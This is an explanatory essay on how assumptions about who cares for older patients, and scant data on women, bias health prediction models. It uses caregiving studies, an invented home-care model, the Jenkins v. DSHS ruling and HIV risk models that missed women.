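Data from Northern Ireland fill part of the gap in the Dutch study. In *Gender differences in care home admission risk*, McCann, Donnelly and O'Reilly (2012) asked why women enter care homes more often than men of the same age and health. Two possible reasons were that older men are unwilling to do what they see as women's work and that they are physically less able to do it. The researchers followed 20,830 people aged 65 and over, each living with a partner in a household of two, for six years after the 2001 census,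 and 415 of them moved into a care home.

McCann wrote in a blog post about the study that women were 36% more likely than men to be admitted, after allowing for the person's own age and health. The difference disappeared when the team also allowed for the partner's age. Husbands in the study were about five years older than their wives on average, so a woman of 80 would typically have a husband of 85, while a man of 80 would have a wife of 75, who is much more likely to be able to lift him out of a chair. Without the partner's age in the model, sex acted as a proxy for it.

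McCann concludes that age, rather than unwillingness, explains why older men do less caring. The study supports this for care home admission, but does not show that husbands and wives do the same amount of caring. A husband who helps for 15 hours a week may still keep his spouse out of a care home, even if a wife would help for 26. With only 415 admissions, the team could also have missed a modest difference between the sexes.

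Parkinson's disease gradually impairs movement and often memory, so people with it need more help over time. In *Contributors to Gender Disparities in Parkinson's Disease Caregiving*, Horn, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that among patients at 16 American clinics between 2016 and 2018, 20.7% of 1,663 women and 14.2% of 3,005 men had no carer.

The team then added possible explanations to a regression a few at a time. Sex still predicted who had a carer after they added age, race, education and employment, and then other health problems and disease severity. It stopped being a significant predictor when they added marital status. Married patients had 16.5 times the odds of having a carer. Women with Parkinson's were less likely than men with the disease to be married (81.5% against 92.0%) and five times as likely to be widowed.

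If patient records include marital status, a model that predicts whether a patient has a carer could probably leave out sex and lose very little accuracy. Without marital status, the model will use sex as a proxy for it. The model would then underestimate a married woman's chance of having a carer, because many of the women in its training data were widows.

Marital status is also a proxy for having a carer, and it can be misleading for individuals. Among people in the Parkinson's study who had no carer, 54.7% of the men and 30.4% of the women were married or living with a partner. Some of them may not have needed a carer yet, and others may have had a spouse who was ill.

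Living with somebody is a poor proxy for having help at home. In McCann and O'Reilly's *Admission to care homes for older people*, a briefing on 51,619 older people in Northern Ireland, those who lived with a spouse were less likely to enter a care home than those who lived alone, and the risk was about as low for those who lived with a son or daughter. Those who lived with a brother or sister had roughly the same risk as those who lived alone. A hospital form with a single box for "lives alone" would count people who live with a sibling as having help at home.

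Housing data can carry information about family care. McCann and O'Reilly found that homeowners were about 20% less likely than renters to enter a care home, after allowing for health and living arrangements. The value of the house made no difference, although owners of cheaper houses were in poorer health. They think families provide more care when they would otherwise have to sell the home to pay for a place. If they are right, a model that uses housing to predict care home admission will partly reflect families' financial reasons for providing care, which a developer could easily mistake for a difference in health.

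### Studies in which husbands do as much as wives

Several more recent studies found little or no difference between husbands and wives in caregiving. Langner and Furstenberg studied 538 German couples, average age 69, in which one partner began to need care between 2001 and 2015. According to Oxford University's *Men take care of their spouses just as well as women* (2018), the men increased their hours of care as much as the women did and ended up giving similar amounts. When the partner was severely ill, the men increased their housework more than the women did.

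This is better evidence about how spouses respond to illness than a single survey, because it follows the same couples from before the illness. Men and women still differed when the need was milder. Women did more housework and errands for a slightly ill husband than men did for a slightly ill wife, because they had already been doing more. The sexes also differed in couples where the partner's need for care was not officially recognised, unless the couple had no other household help. An official register is most likely to miss those couples.

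In *Why do spouses provide personal care?*, Swinkels, van Tilburg and Broese van Groenou (2021) followed married people in the Netherlands until they first needed help with things like washing and dressing. Of the 221 people who needed help (132 husbands and 89 wives), 142 got it from their spouse. Wives' odds of getting help from their spouse were 0.84 times those of husbands, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 1.46, so the data are compatible with wives having about half the odds that husbands had or nearly one and a half times the odds.

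The spouse's age mattered much more. The predicted chance of getting care from a spouse was 90% if the spouse was 60 and 40% if the spouse was 90. It was 73% if the spouse was managing without care and 35% if the spouse needed care too. This agrees with the Northern Irish results. The earlier Dutch study lacked this information about the spouse.

Swinkels and colleagues sampled only people who were getting help from somebody. A woman who needed help with washing but got none from her husband or a care worker would not be in the sample. The team also left out housework, because it is hard to say when ordinary chores become care.

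They also found that spouses were providing less care over time. The predicted chance of getting personal care from a spouse fell from 78% among people who began to need it in 1996 to 53% among those who began to need it in 2016. The team could not say why, but suggested that paid care had become easier to get or that people felt less obliged to provide care themselves. A model trained on Dutch records from the 1990s would now overestimate how many married people get this help from a spouse.

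Wong, Elderkamp-de Groot and colleagues (2010), in *Predictors of Long-Term Care Utilization by Dutch Hospital Patients aged 65+*, had far more data. They followed 262,439 people who had been in hospital and had no paid care beforehand. Having a spouse roughly halved the relative risk of going into a nursing home. After adjusting for having a spouse, age and illness, women were about as likely as men to go into one (risk ratio 0.97), but more likely to get paid care at home (1.22). The researchers had no information on how disabled the patients were. Excluding people who already had paid care would also have removed many of the women whom Schenk and colleagues were interested in.

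The American survey of 1993 is the outlier, though it is unclear how much its date explains this. Its participants were 70 or over, and many of the husbands had been born before the First World War. The survey counted hours of unpaid help from anybody, whereas the German study measured what the spouse did. In the Parkinson's study, the newest of these, which included American couples, male and female carers reported similar hours. The women reported more strain, scoring 19.7 against 14.8 for the men, and 42.7% of them had less time for other family members, compared with 25.8% of the men. The women were also looking after people with more severe disability, which may account for some of the strain. Only 656 carers answered that survey, and the clinics did not choose them at random.

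On this evidence, a rule that a husband can't look after his wife, or that any wife can look after her husband, would be wrong for a lot of couples now. The spouse's age and health are better guides than sex, and a health service would have to ask about them because they are not in the patient's record.

### Tasks that some people never did

Assumptions about care can enter health data through predictors as well as labels. One such predictor is a score for how well a patient copes with everyday life, such as the Lawton scale, a common measure of instrumental activities. It covers using the telephone, shopping, cooking, housework, laundry, transport, taking medicines and handling money. In its usual form, a person gets a point for each task they can do alone. A low total may lead a doctor to suspect dementia or a hospital to arrange help.

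Many older men have never done the laundry. *Proposition of a corrected measure of the Lawton instrumental activities* reports how many patients had never done each task, and compares the usual score with one that corrects for this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Never did laundry | 0.6% | 61.4% |
| Never cooked | 0.3% | 33.1% |
| Never did housework | 0.2% | 25.9% |
| Average score, usual method | 4.72 | 3.49 |
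| Average score, corrected | 4.82 | 4.26 |

Women scored 1.23 points higher than men with the usual method and 0.56 points higher with the correction, so more than half of the men's apparent disadvantage came from tasks they had never done. Seventeen per cent of women had also never done at least one task. Almost all women had cooked, cleaned and done laundry, so the missing task must nearly always have been another one, such as handling money. Married patients also scored lower than widowed ones, 3.87 against 5.17, and the correction narrowed that difference too. A widow has to do everything herself, so the scale will tend to make her look more capable than a married woman in the same health whose husband pays the bills.

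*Relationships and gender differences within and between assessments*, a study of Swedish patients having rehabilitation at home, found that staff rated women as more independent than men in cooking and housework. Among patients who lived alone, women and men did not differ. The researchers suspect that assessors may have scored women on what they could still do and men on whether they knew how. They also note that the test left out jobs that men of that generation did, such as car maintenance and small repairs.

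Brinkley, Stites and colleagues (2022), in *Research Centers Collaborative Network Workshop on Sex and Gender Differences in Aging*, note that women report more limitations than men with instrumental tasks such as cooking and handling money, and that expectations about who does these tasks probably distort the comparison. They rely on *Gendered Expectations Distort Male-Female Differences in Instrumental Activities of Daily Living* (2019). The distortion can go either way, probably depending on how a questionnaire treats a task the person has never tried. If a nurse records that a man who has never cooked can't cook, he looks more disabled than he is. If the form asks whether poor health makes cooking difficult, he may well answer no, and he will look healthier than a woman who cooks every day and has noticed that it is getting harder.

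Whether a correction is right depends on what the score is for. A man who has never cooked has not lost the ability to cook, so counting this against him is a mistake if the doctor is looking for signs of dementia. But if his wife has just died and a hospital wants to know whether he can go home, he does need somebody to provide meals. A corrected score would hide that need, so a single total can't serve both purposes.

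*The interaction between instrumental activities of daily living and dual sensory function*, a Chinese survey, omitted the questions on cooking, housework and laundry for men, so women could score from 0 to 8 and men from 0 to 5. This avoids penalising men for tasks they never learned, but it assumes that someone else does those tasks for them. The survey therefore cannot identify a widower who cannot cook for himself. If a developer put both totals into one model without rescaling them, a man with the full score of 5 would look like a woman who had lost three abilities.

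A longer list of tasks may reduce the problem. *Measuring self-reported ability to perform activities of daily living* tested a 31-item questionnaire and found that men and women of equal overall ability answered three items differently. Men found combing their hair and the weekly shopping relatively easier, and women found light daily cleaning relatively easier. The differences were too small to change anyone's overall score significantly. On the Lawton scale, three of the eight items are cooking, housework and laundry, so only five other tasks can balance them.

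## How does an assumption about care change a model's output?

Suppose a hospital uses records like the Dutch care register to train a model. The model estimates which patients will receive paid care at home after they leave. This invented formula is much simpler than a real one would be:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8 × (daily tasks the patient needs help with) − 1.2 if the patient lives with a wife − 0.2 if the patient lives with a husband

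The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 give 50%. Three patients each need help with three tasks, say washing, dressing and cooking.

| Patient | Log-odds | Estimated probability | Flagged at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | −2 + 2.4 = 0.4 | 60% | Yes |
| Woman living with a husband | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 55% | Yes |
| Man living with a wife | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 | 31% | No |

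The hospital sends a care planner to everyone whose estimate is 50% or more, so the man with a wife is the only one of the three who gets no visit. He would reach 50% only if he needed help with a fourth task. In this formula, having a wife lowers the estimate as much as needing help with one and a half fewer tasks, while having a husband lowers it as much as needing help with a quarter of a task less. The odds ratios are 0.30 for a wife and 0.82 for a husband, which are weaker effects than the 0.13 and 0.77 that Schenk and colleagues found for partners in the Netherlands.

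An assumption about care can enter a health prediction model in four ways: the label may reflect it, a predictor may act as a proxy for it, someone may write it in as an explicit rule, or the model's decisions may feed it back into the next round of training data.

### A biased label

If 31 of every 100 men like this one received paid care in the past, 31% is the right answer for a model built to predict who will receive it. But the hospital wanted to know who needs paid care, and the model has learned only who received it. The label is biased if some of the other 69 needed paid care and assessors assumed that their wives would cope. As with the Dutch register, the records cannot show whether that happened, so somebody would have to ask the families.

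The best-known example of label bias in health care concerns race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. Its developers left race out and trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, as a stand-in for need. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients found it harder to get care and trusted doctors less.

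The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If the tool had treated equally sick patients alike, the share of Black patients among those it selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the full study, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the researchers also tried other labels on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model trained on total costs, and 26.7% in one trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, a new label that combined costs with illness cut the bias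 by 86% on one measure.

A hospital could also change its label for home care by having a nurse visit patients a month after discharge and count the tasks that nobody is helping them with. That would cost money, whereas the payment records already exist.

### A predictor that stands in for help at home

"Lives with a wife" is a proxy for having help. The model has no field for the wife's health, so it applies the same weight to every man with a wife, including one whose wife is 88 and has had a stroke herself.

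Other predictors can stand in for how much a patient uses health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with stroke but identify people who see doctors often.

Published models of what happens to patients after hospital often include marital status. *Factors influencing home discharge after inpatient rehabilitation of older patients* (Everink, van Haastregt and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 18 studies, three of which reported an odds ratio for marital status. *The association of marital status with kidney cancer surgery morbidity* (Tang, Valovska and colleagues, 2023) looked at American patients who had planned operations. *Unplanned Readmission within 28 Days of Hospital Discharge* (Shebeshi, Dolja-Gore and Byles, 2020) followed Australian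 women with an average age of 82 after an emergency stay. The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of each ratio, which is the weight marital status would have in a formula like the invented one.

| Patients | Outcome and comparison | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,793 after a hip replacement (Everink and colleagues) | Going home, married against unmarried | 2.42 | +0.88 |
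| 9,240 with a brain injury (Everink and colleagues) | Going home, unmarried against married | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| 1,480 male veterans after a leg amputation (Everink and colleagues) | Going home, married against unmarried | 1.51 | +0.41 |
| 106,752 after kidney surgery (Tang and colleagues) | Going home, married against unmarried | 2.92 | +1.07 |
| 2,056 older women (Shebeshi and colleagues) | Unplanned return to hospital, no partner against partner | 1.43 | +0.36 |

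The last ratio is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the event happens. The others are odds ratios, and a large odds ratio can correspond to a small difference in probability. Tang and colleagues estimated that marriage raised the chance of going home by only 2.2 percentage points at age 40 and 6.7 points at age 80, because most patients went home anyway.

None of these studies separates the effect of having a wife from that of having a husband. The only study restricted to men found the smallest effect on going home, but its patients had lost a leg, so it is hard to compare with the others.

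Going home is also partly a decision by staff. If a nurse sends a man home believing that his wife will cope, the record will show a married patient going home, whether or not the nurse was right. In three of the studies reviewed by Everink and colleagues, Black patients had between 1.23 and 2.02 times the odds of white patients of going home. Their families may have preferred to look after them, or they may have had less access to good nursing homes. The label "went home" does not distinguish between these explanations.

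In the kidney study, married patients were no more likely than unmarried ones to be readmitted (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). This suggests that sending more of them home was reasonably safe, though readmission rates don't measure the work their spouses did. Shebeshi and colleagues did find more unplanned readmissions among women without a partner, but their patients were about 20 years older than those who had kidney surgery and had been admitted as emergencies.

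The weight's effect on a patient depends on what the hospital uses the score for. A readmission model with these weights would give a woman without a partner a higher score, and the hospital might then phone her or send a nurse. A married woman with the same illnesses would be less likely to get this help. Tang and colleagues suggest that surgeons should expect unmarried patients to need more help after discharge. They also suggest that this may influence whether surgeons remove part of a kidney, which is the harder operation, or all of it.

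### A rule that somebody wrote

In 2003 Washington State built an assumption about care into the formula that set home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. An assessor scored each client on memory, behaviour, illness and ability to manage daily tasks. A computer tool used the scores to put the client in one of 14 groups, each with a set number of hours between 29 and 420 a month, and then subtracted hours for help from family and friends.

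Under the "shared living rule", the tool treated a client's need for help with cooking, housework, shopping and firewood as already met if the client lived with their paid carer. The state reasoned that the carer had to cook and clean for the household anyway.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Jenkins v. DSHS* (2007) puts the cut in paid care hours at 15%. David Jenkins, who had HIV/AIDS and liver failure and was cared for by his partner, went from 185 hours a month to 153, a 17% cut. The state had found that live-in carers spent 33% to 42% of their time on household tasks, but it did not explain how it got 15% from those figures. Tommye Myers, a diabetic woman on dialysis, was cared for by her son, who lived with her. He estimated that her special diet and other needs added 153 hours of shopping, cooking and housework a month to what he did for the rest of the family, and after the cut the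 state paid him for only 153 hours for all of her care.

A majority of five justices struck the rule down. Medicaid law requires a state to give comparable help to people with comparable needs, and the state had presumed that clients with live-in carers needed less help without checking any of them. The clients had no way to show that the presumption was wrong in their case. The court did not decide the clients' arguments under disability discrimination law and the constitution because the Medicaid claim settled the matter.

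Justice Fairhurst, who dissented, pointed out that the whole tool consisted of presumptions of this kind. A client with cerebral palsy counted as "clinically complex" only if their daily tasks score was above 14, and no client could argue that the cut-off was wrong for them. The tool set hours by group, so nobody had measured how many hours any individual client needed. She thought the majority's reasoning could invalidate every formula for sharing out public help.

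She was right that the hours were never set individually. But assessors asked other clients whether somebody already helped them with cooking and shopping, and didn't ask clients who lived with their carers. A state can stop presuming that these clients already have such help and still use a formula.

The Washington Department of Social and Health Services (2008) deleted the clause on live-in carers but kept the deductions for unpaid help that a client actually receives. If a friend helps with bathing less than a quarter of the time, the client's need for help with bathing counts at 75%. If the friend helps more than three-quarters of the time, it counts at 15%. When two clients share a home, the tool must still presume that their need for help with cooking, housework, shopping and firewood is at least partly met.

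According to the Associated Press (2014), the court also upheld a $57 million verdict against the state for 22,000 carers whose pay the old rule had cut. However, ElderLawAnswers' *Medicaid Recipients' Class Action Against Washington State* reports that a federal judge ruled for the state in December 2008, in a class action over the same rule.

An explicit rule is easier to challenge than a weight that a computer has fitted to records. Jenkins's lawyers could point to a clause, but the man with a wife in the invented example would have to get the formula and work out that the weight of −1.2 was the reason nobody came.

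### A feedback loop

The hospital in the invented example will retrain its model on newer records, and the model will have helped to produce them. Suppose that staff follow the model in half of all cases, arranging paid care for every patient it flags and for nobody else. In the other half they decide as they did before. After a year, the records for patients who need help with three tasks look like this:

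| Patient | Got paid care before the model | Got paid care after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 60% | 80% |
| Woman living with a husband | 55% | 78% |
| Man living with a wife | 31% | 16% |

Nobody's needs have changed, but the gap between the man with a wife and the person living alone has grown from 29 points to 64. If the new model fits these records well, it will estimate about 16% for the man with a wife. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have caught him in the first year but would miss him now.

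The threshold also determines whether the feedback loop raises or lowers later predictions. If the hospital had set it at 30% from the start, the model would have flagged him, and about 66% of men like him would have had paid care after a year. With either threshold, the new records would seem to confirm the hospital's choice.

Kusner and Loftus, in an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, warn that the usual way of building models, predicting one short-term outcome, can hide effects like these. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a version of this problem because the programme they studied was meant to improve patients' health and admitted them partly on their scores. If it had worked very well, the patients with the highest scores would have looked healthier than they would have without it. The researchers therefore ran several tests to rule out a large effect before they used health to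 judge the scores.

Staff can break the loop by overruling the model, but they may not do it much. In the care programme, doctors reviewed the patients and had a say in who joined, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A hospital could also have a nurse assess a few randomly chosen unflagged patients and record what help they need. Otherwise its records will contain very little about men whom the model wrongly passed over.

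### Deleting the sex field

The hospital might try to fix this by deleting sex and recording only "lives with a spouse". If half of the three-task patients with spouses are women, the new estimate for all of them is 43%, the average of 55% and 31%. The man with a wife still gets no visit, and now the woman with a husband doesn't get one either.

Without a sex field, a model may still infer patients' sex. Hospital records include prostate tests, pregnancies, height and hormone prescriptions, and a model with enough predictors can combine these to much the same effect as recorded sex. Kusner and Loftus point out that removing suspect data is difficult because most of the remaining data carry traces of the same history, so developers must either discard nearly everything or keep biased data. The cost model had no race field, yet its scores still disadvantaged Black patients.

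Images can reveal sex too. Sybil is a machine learning model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one chest scan alone. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested it on 5,911 scans from an American screening trial. The area under the curve was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. At a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 10%, Sybil caught 66% of the cancers in women and 53% of those in men, even though about 60% of the people in its training data were men.

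Sybil's developers had already shown that it could predict a person's sex, height and weight from the scan. Gaur and colleagues suspect that it uses such information as a shortcut, though their evidence is indirect. When they compared women and men of similar height, the gap shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. A different model, which uses only a small block of the scan around each suspicious spot, performed equally well for both sexes (0.89).

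The size of the gap is also uncertain. In *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2023) tested Sybil on 10,573 newer scans from two Boston hospitals and found no difference between the sexes in predicting cancer within one year, with an area under the curve of 0.89 for both. A difference appeared at six years (0.88 for women and 0.79 for men), but only 217 scans had that much follow-up. Gaur and colleagues also used the one-year score, so the two studies' results conflict on the same measure. Both studies still show that leaving sex off the input form does not guarantee equal performance.

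Leaving out a predictor can still be the right choice. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out a condition for when it is. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the predictor in question and X all the other predictors. Leaving out Z gives better predictions of Y if

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0, or E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

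The condition is that, among patients who are alike on everything else, the predictor either has no relation to the true outcome or is related to it in the wrong direction. The proof covers models in which Z adds a fixed amount to the prediction, so for a logistic model like the invented one, the condition is only a guide.

In their main example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch more. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher risk score. Something similar could happen with home care. Suppose two men, one married and one not, both had paid care last year. If assessors are stricter with married men, the married man probably had to be in a worse state to get it. A model that predicts paid care will still give him a lower score because he has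 a wife.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on data that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitate the original patient records. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 predictors and the other on the 128 left after removing demographic details and past costs. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had, and it selected more Black patients. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so counts of diagnosed diseases are also biased, and the test may understate the difference.

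To apply the condition, the hospital has to decide what it means by need. If need means how much help a man requires with washing, dressing and cooking, the hospital should leave his wife out of the model, because she makes no difference once the tasks are counted. If need means the help he still lacks after his wife has done what she can, she does matter, and it would be better to ask her what she can do than to use a weight of −1.2.

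## Why did models that predict HIV risk miss women?

Label bias, which caused many of the problems in the home care example, matters less for HIV because the label comes from a blood test. Several HIV models still worked badly for women because their training data included very few women with HIV, and because a woman's risk often depends on her partner, whose medical history is not in her record.

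Doctors can use these models to decide whom to offer PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid getting it. PrEP is taken as a daily pill or as an injection every few months, and it prevents nearly all infections when taken as directed. Women account for about 20% of new HIV diagnoses in the United States but only 7% of PrEP users, according to *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

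### The Kaiser Permanente model of 2019

The best-known failure is a Kaiser Permanente model with 44 predictors, which Julia Marcus and her colleagues built from the records of 3.7 million patients in Northern California and published in 2019. It flagged 2.2% of patients as at high risk of HIV infection within three years. Kaiser Permanente's *Prediction tool could identify more patients at risk of getting HIV* reports results for men and women separately.

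| | Acquired HIV | Flagged beforehand | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69 | 32 | 46.4% |
| Women | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 83 | 32 | 38.6% |

The overall figure of 38.6% gives no hint that the model missed every woman.

The model missed all 14 women who acquired HIV, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for women may be higher than zero. A model that catches 23% of women who acquire HIV would miss all of a random 14 about one time in 40, so 23% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. That is half the men's figure. If the model were as sensitive for women as for men, it would miss all 14 about one time in 6,000.

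The same model performed well for both white and African American patients, whereas simpler models were less likely to identify the African Americans who became infected. A developer who checked the results only by race would have been satisfied with the model.

### Few infected women and one threshold

Another model from 2019 shows how little data on women such projects had. Krakower, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm to identify candidates*, used the records of 1,155,966 patients of Atrius Health, a group of clinics in Massachusetts. Women made up 57% of the patients but only 30 of the 150 who acquired HIV between 2007 and 2015. That is far too few cases to work out which of the 134 potential predictors matter for women. Krakower and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

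Women's lower base rate of HIV matters too. About 24 per 100,000 men at Atrius acquired HIV over the period, compared with fewer than 5 per 100,000 women. The team flagged everyone whose score was in the top 2%, whatever their sex. Few women have a risk that high, so even a perfectly calibrated model would flag few of them. Its sensitivity would then be lower for women than for men, and it would fail the fairness test known as equal opportunity.

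The choice of threshold greatly affected how many new HIV infections the model caught at Atrius. In 2016 the model flagged 1.8% of patients and caught 6 of the 16 new infections. If the team had flagged the 9% of patients with the highest scores, it would have caught 15. Krakower and colleagues did not report accuracy for women separately, so it is unclear how many of the nine additional infections were in women.

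Despite all this, a model can have a high area under the curve, which measures how often it ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. The Atrius model's was 0.86. A score that gave one point for being male and nothing else would already reach about 0.69 on the same patients. A random infected patient is a man 80% of the time, and a random uninfected patient is a woman 57% of the time, so an infected man correctly outranks an uninfected woman in 46% of pairs. In another 46%, both patients have the same sex and the score is tied, which counts as half right. Sex therefore accounts for a good part of the model's apparent skill, but it doesn't help distinguish one woman's risk from another's.

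### Predictors that describe men

Models developed from mostly male cases end up with predictors that mostly identify men. *Development of a predictive model for identifying women vulnerable to HIV* (Friedman, Shankaran and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples being male, sex between men and prescriptions for erectile dysfunction. Because the records at Atrius did not include the sex of patients' partners, Krakower's team added signs of anal sex, such as tests for rectal infections, to identify transgender people and men who have sex with men more reliably.

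In the final Atrius model, being male has a weight of 1.87, which multiplies the predicted odds of HIV by about 6.5. Suppose a man and a woman have both had contact with a sexually transmitted infection and match on every other predictor, except that she has also had HIV counselling and a standard HIV test in the past two years. The counselling adds 1.10 to her score and the test about 0.51, but she still scores lower than the man because the total of 1.61 is less than the 1.87 he gets for being male.

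Many of the other predictors record something a doctor did, such as ordering an HIV test or injecting the penicillin used for syphilis. Doctors tend to do these things when they suspect a risk, and Liu and colleagues cite research showing that doctors underestimate women's vulnerability to HIV. If a doctor never considers that a woman might be at risk, her record contains no tests or counselling and the model gives her a low score. If she has HIV, it may also go undiagnosed, and then her label in the data is wrong too.

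Krakower and colleagues worry that models built on health care variables could widen existing gaps if those variables differ by race, ethnicity or gender. They also see a possible benefit, since an objective score might correct for doctors' own biases. Both effects are plausible, and the Kaiser Permanente results suggest that the benefit reached Black patients but not women.

### A risk that comes from a partner

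Jonathan Volk, the 2019 study's senior author, told Kaiser Permanente that a woman's risk may depend on her partner's risk factors, which the model's variables do not capture. For example, a woman's only partner might be her husband, who injects drugs and has HIV without knowing it. If her record shows the same contraceptive prescriptions and cervical screening as that of a neighbour whose husband is uninfected, no analysis of those records can distinguish the two women.

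Friedman and colleagues call it paradoxical that models do worse for women, who use more preventive health care than men on average and so should have records with more for a model to learn from. But longer records help only if they contain the relevant facts, and hospital records contain little about sexual behaviour. Of the 240 women whose records the researchers analysed in Chicago, only 37% had a note of a male partner and 7% a note of condom use.

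Official criteria for PrEP have a similar weakness. American guidelines rely on a woman knowing about her partner's risk or on a doctor finding a sexually transmitted infection, which often has no symptoms. In Chicago, 2 of 48 women with a new HIV diagnosis had a record of chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis in the previous two years. In the study by Liu and colleagues, at most 10 of 1,458 had such a record in the previous year. A rule that required one of these infections would have missed nearly all of these women.

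Researchers can ask women about their partners directly. One score for African women uses whether a woman lives with a partner, whether he supports her financially and whether he has other partners, along with her age, alcohol use and infections. The 64% of women it flagged accounted for 91% of new HIV infections, and its area under the curve was 0.71, which is useful but not outstanding. Some women do not know whether their partners have other partners, and the score only works if someone has time to ask the questions.

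### Models built only for women

Friedman's team and Liu's team each left men out altogether, and took all their data from records.

| | Friedman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Two Chicago hospitals | Florida, with one health system each in Georgia and Alabama |
| Women with a new HIV diagnosis | 48 | 1,458 |
| Women without HIV | 192 | 33,155 |
| Method | Logistic regression | Many small decision trees, added one after another |
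| Area under the curve | 0.74 | 0.893 |

The Chicago team found 48 new diagnoses among 55,736 women who had taken an HIV test, and matched each of the 48 with four uninfected women who used the same hospital about as often. A model with only recent sexually transmitted infections and the matching factors had an area under the curve of 0.54, hardly better than chance. Adding age, race, ethnicity, pregnancy, hepatitis C and drug use raised it to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.81). A model with only age, race, ethnicity and the matching factors reached 0.69.

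Pregnancy was the newest of these predictors. In the two years before diagnosis, 37.5% of the women with HIV had been pregnant, compared with 23.4% of the women without HIV. Friedman and colleagues suggest that pregnancy is a sign of sex without a condom, and that biological changes or a partner's behaviour during pregnancy may also raise the risk. But the evidence is weak. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.69, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 3.86, so there may be no association.

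Offering PrEP when a woman becomes pregnant may also be too late for some. For 17 of the 18 women, the pregnancy appeared in the record within the six months before the HIV diagnosis. American hospitals routinely test pregnant women for HIV, so some of these tests may have found infections that the women had caught before they became pregnant.

Liu and colleagues had 30 times as many cases. Their model predicted whether a woman would be newly diagnosed with HIV in the coming year. It used her age, race, ethnicity and diagnoses, along with data about where she lived, such as income inequality, crime and local rates of HIV. At a threshold that flagged about 20% of women, the model identified 83% of those who were diagnosed.

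If nearly all the patients the Kaiser Permanente model flagged were men, it flagged about 4% of men and caught 46% of their infections. The model by Liu and colleagues did nearly as well for women, catching 42% of their infections when it flagged 5% of them. The comparison is rough because the two studies drew their samples differently, but it suggests that it is possible to predict women's infections from records.

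### How well the women's model would work in a clinic

Women with a new diagnosis made up 4.2% of the sample in this study because the team included only a small random selection of the women without HIV. The share would be far lower in an ordinary clinic, and among the women tested in the two Chicago hospitals it was 0.09% over about six years. As with the Denver score, a lower base rate means a lower positive predictive value. The last column below shows the recalculated value for a clinic where one woman in 1,000 acquires HIV in a year, a rate that is probably still too high.

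| Share of the sample flagged | Sensitivity | Predictive value in the sample | Predictive value at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 36% | about 1.4% |
| 10% | 62% | 26% | about 0.8% |
| 20% | 83% | 17% | about 0.5% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimated risks too high. But they also describe a clinic with 1,000 patients in which a doctor would counsel 200 women and reach 34 who would otherwise acquire HIV, a calculation based on the sample's rate of 4.2%. At a rate of one in 1,000, only one woman in the clinic would otherwise acquire HIV each year, and the doctor would have to counsel roughly 180 women for an 83% chance of reaching her.

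Models that predict HIV risk normally have a low predictive value. Of the 13,463 patients the Kaiser Permanente model flagged, 32 (0.24%) acquired the virus within three years. Even if each flag leads only to a conversation, a clinic needs to know how many conversations to expect.

The high area under the curve is also partly due to age. Women with a new diagnosis were 44 on average and the others were 55, so the model could rank many pairs correctly by giving younger women higher risk scores. Age, race and ethnicity alone gave an area of 0.774. The full model reached 0.894 among women aged 45 and over, but only 0.766 among those under 30. Liu and colleagues think this is because they required at least a year of earlier records and continuous insurance, which older women were more likely to have. Women aged 25 to 44 account for about half of new diagnoses among American women, so the model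 is least accurate for some of the women it could help most.

Eleven of the 20 most influential predictors described social conditions, mostly in the woman's neighbourhood. Some of these probably give the model information about potential partners. One was the share of local people with HIV whose treatment had suppressed the virus, and people with suppressed virus do not pass it on through sex. But a neighbourhood figure is the same for every woman who lives there, so the invented wife and her neighbour would still get the same score. Adding the neighbourhood data to age, race and the clinical predictors that experts had chosen raised the area only from 0.858 to 0.872, which the team calls a marginal gain.

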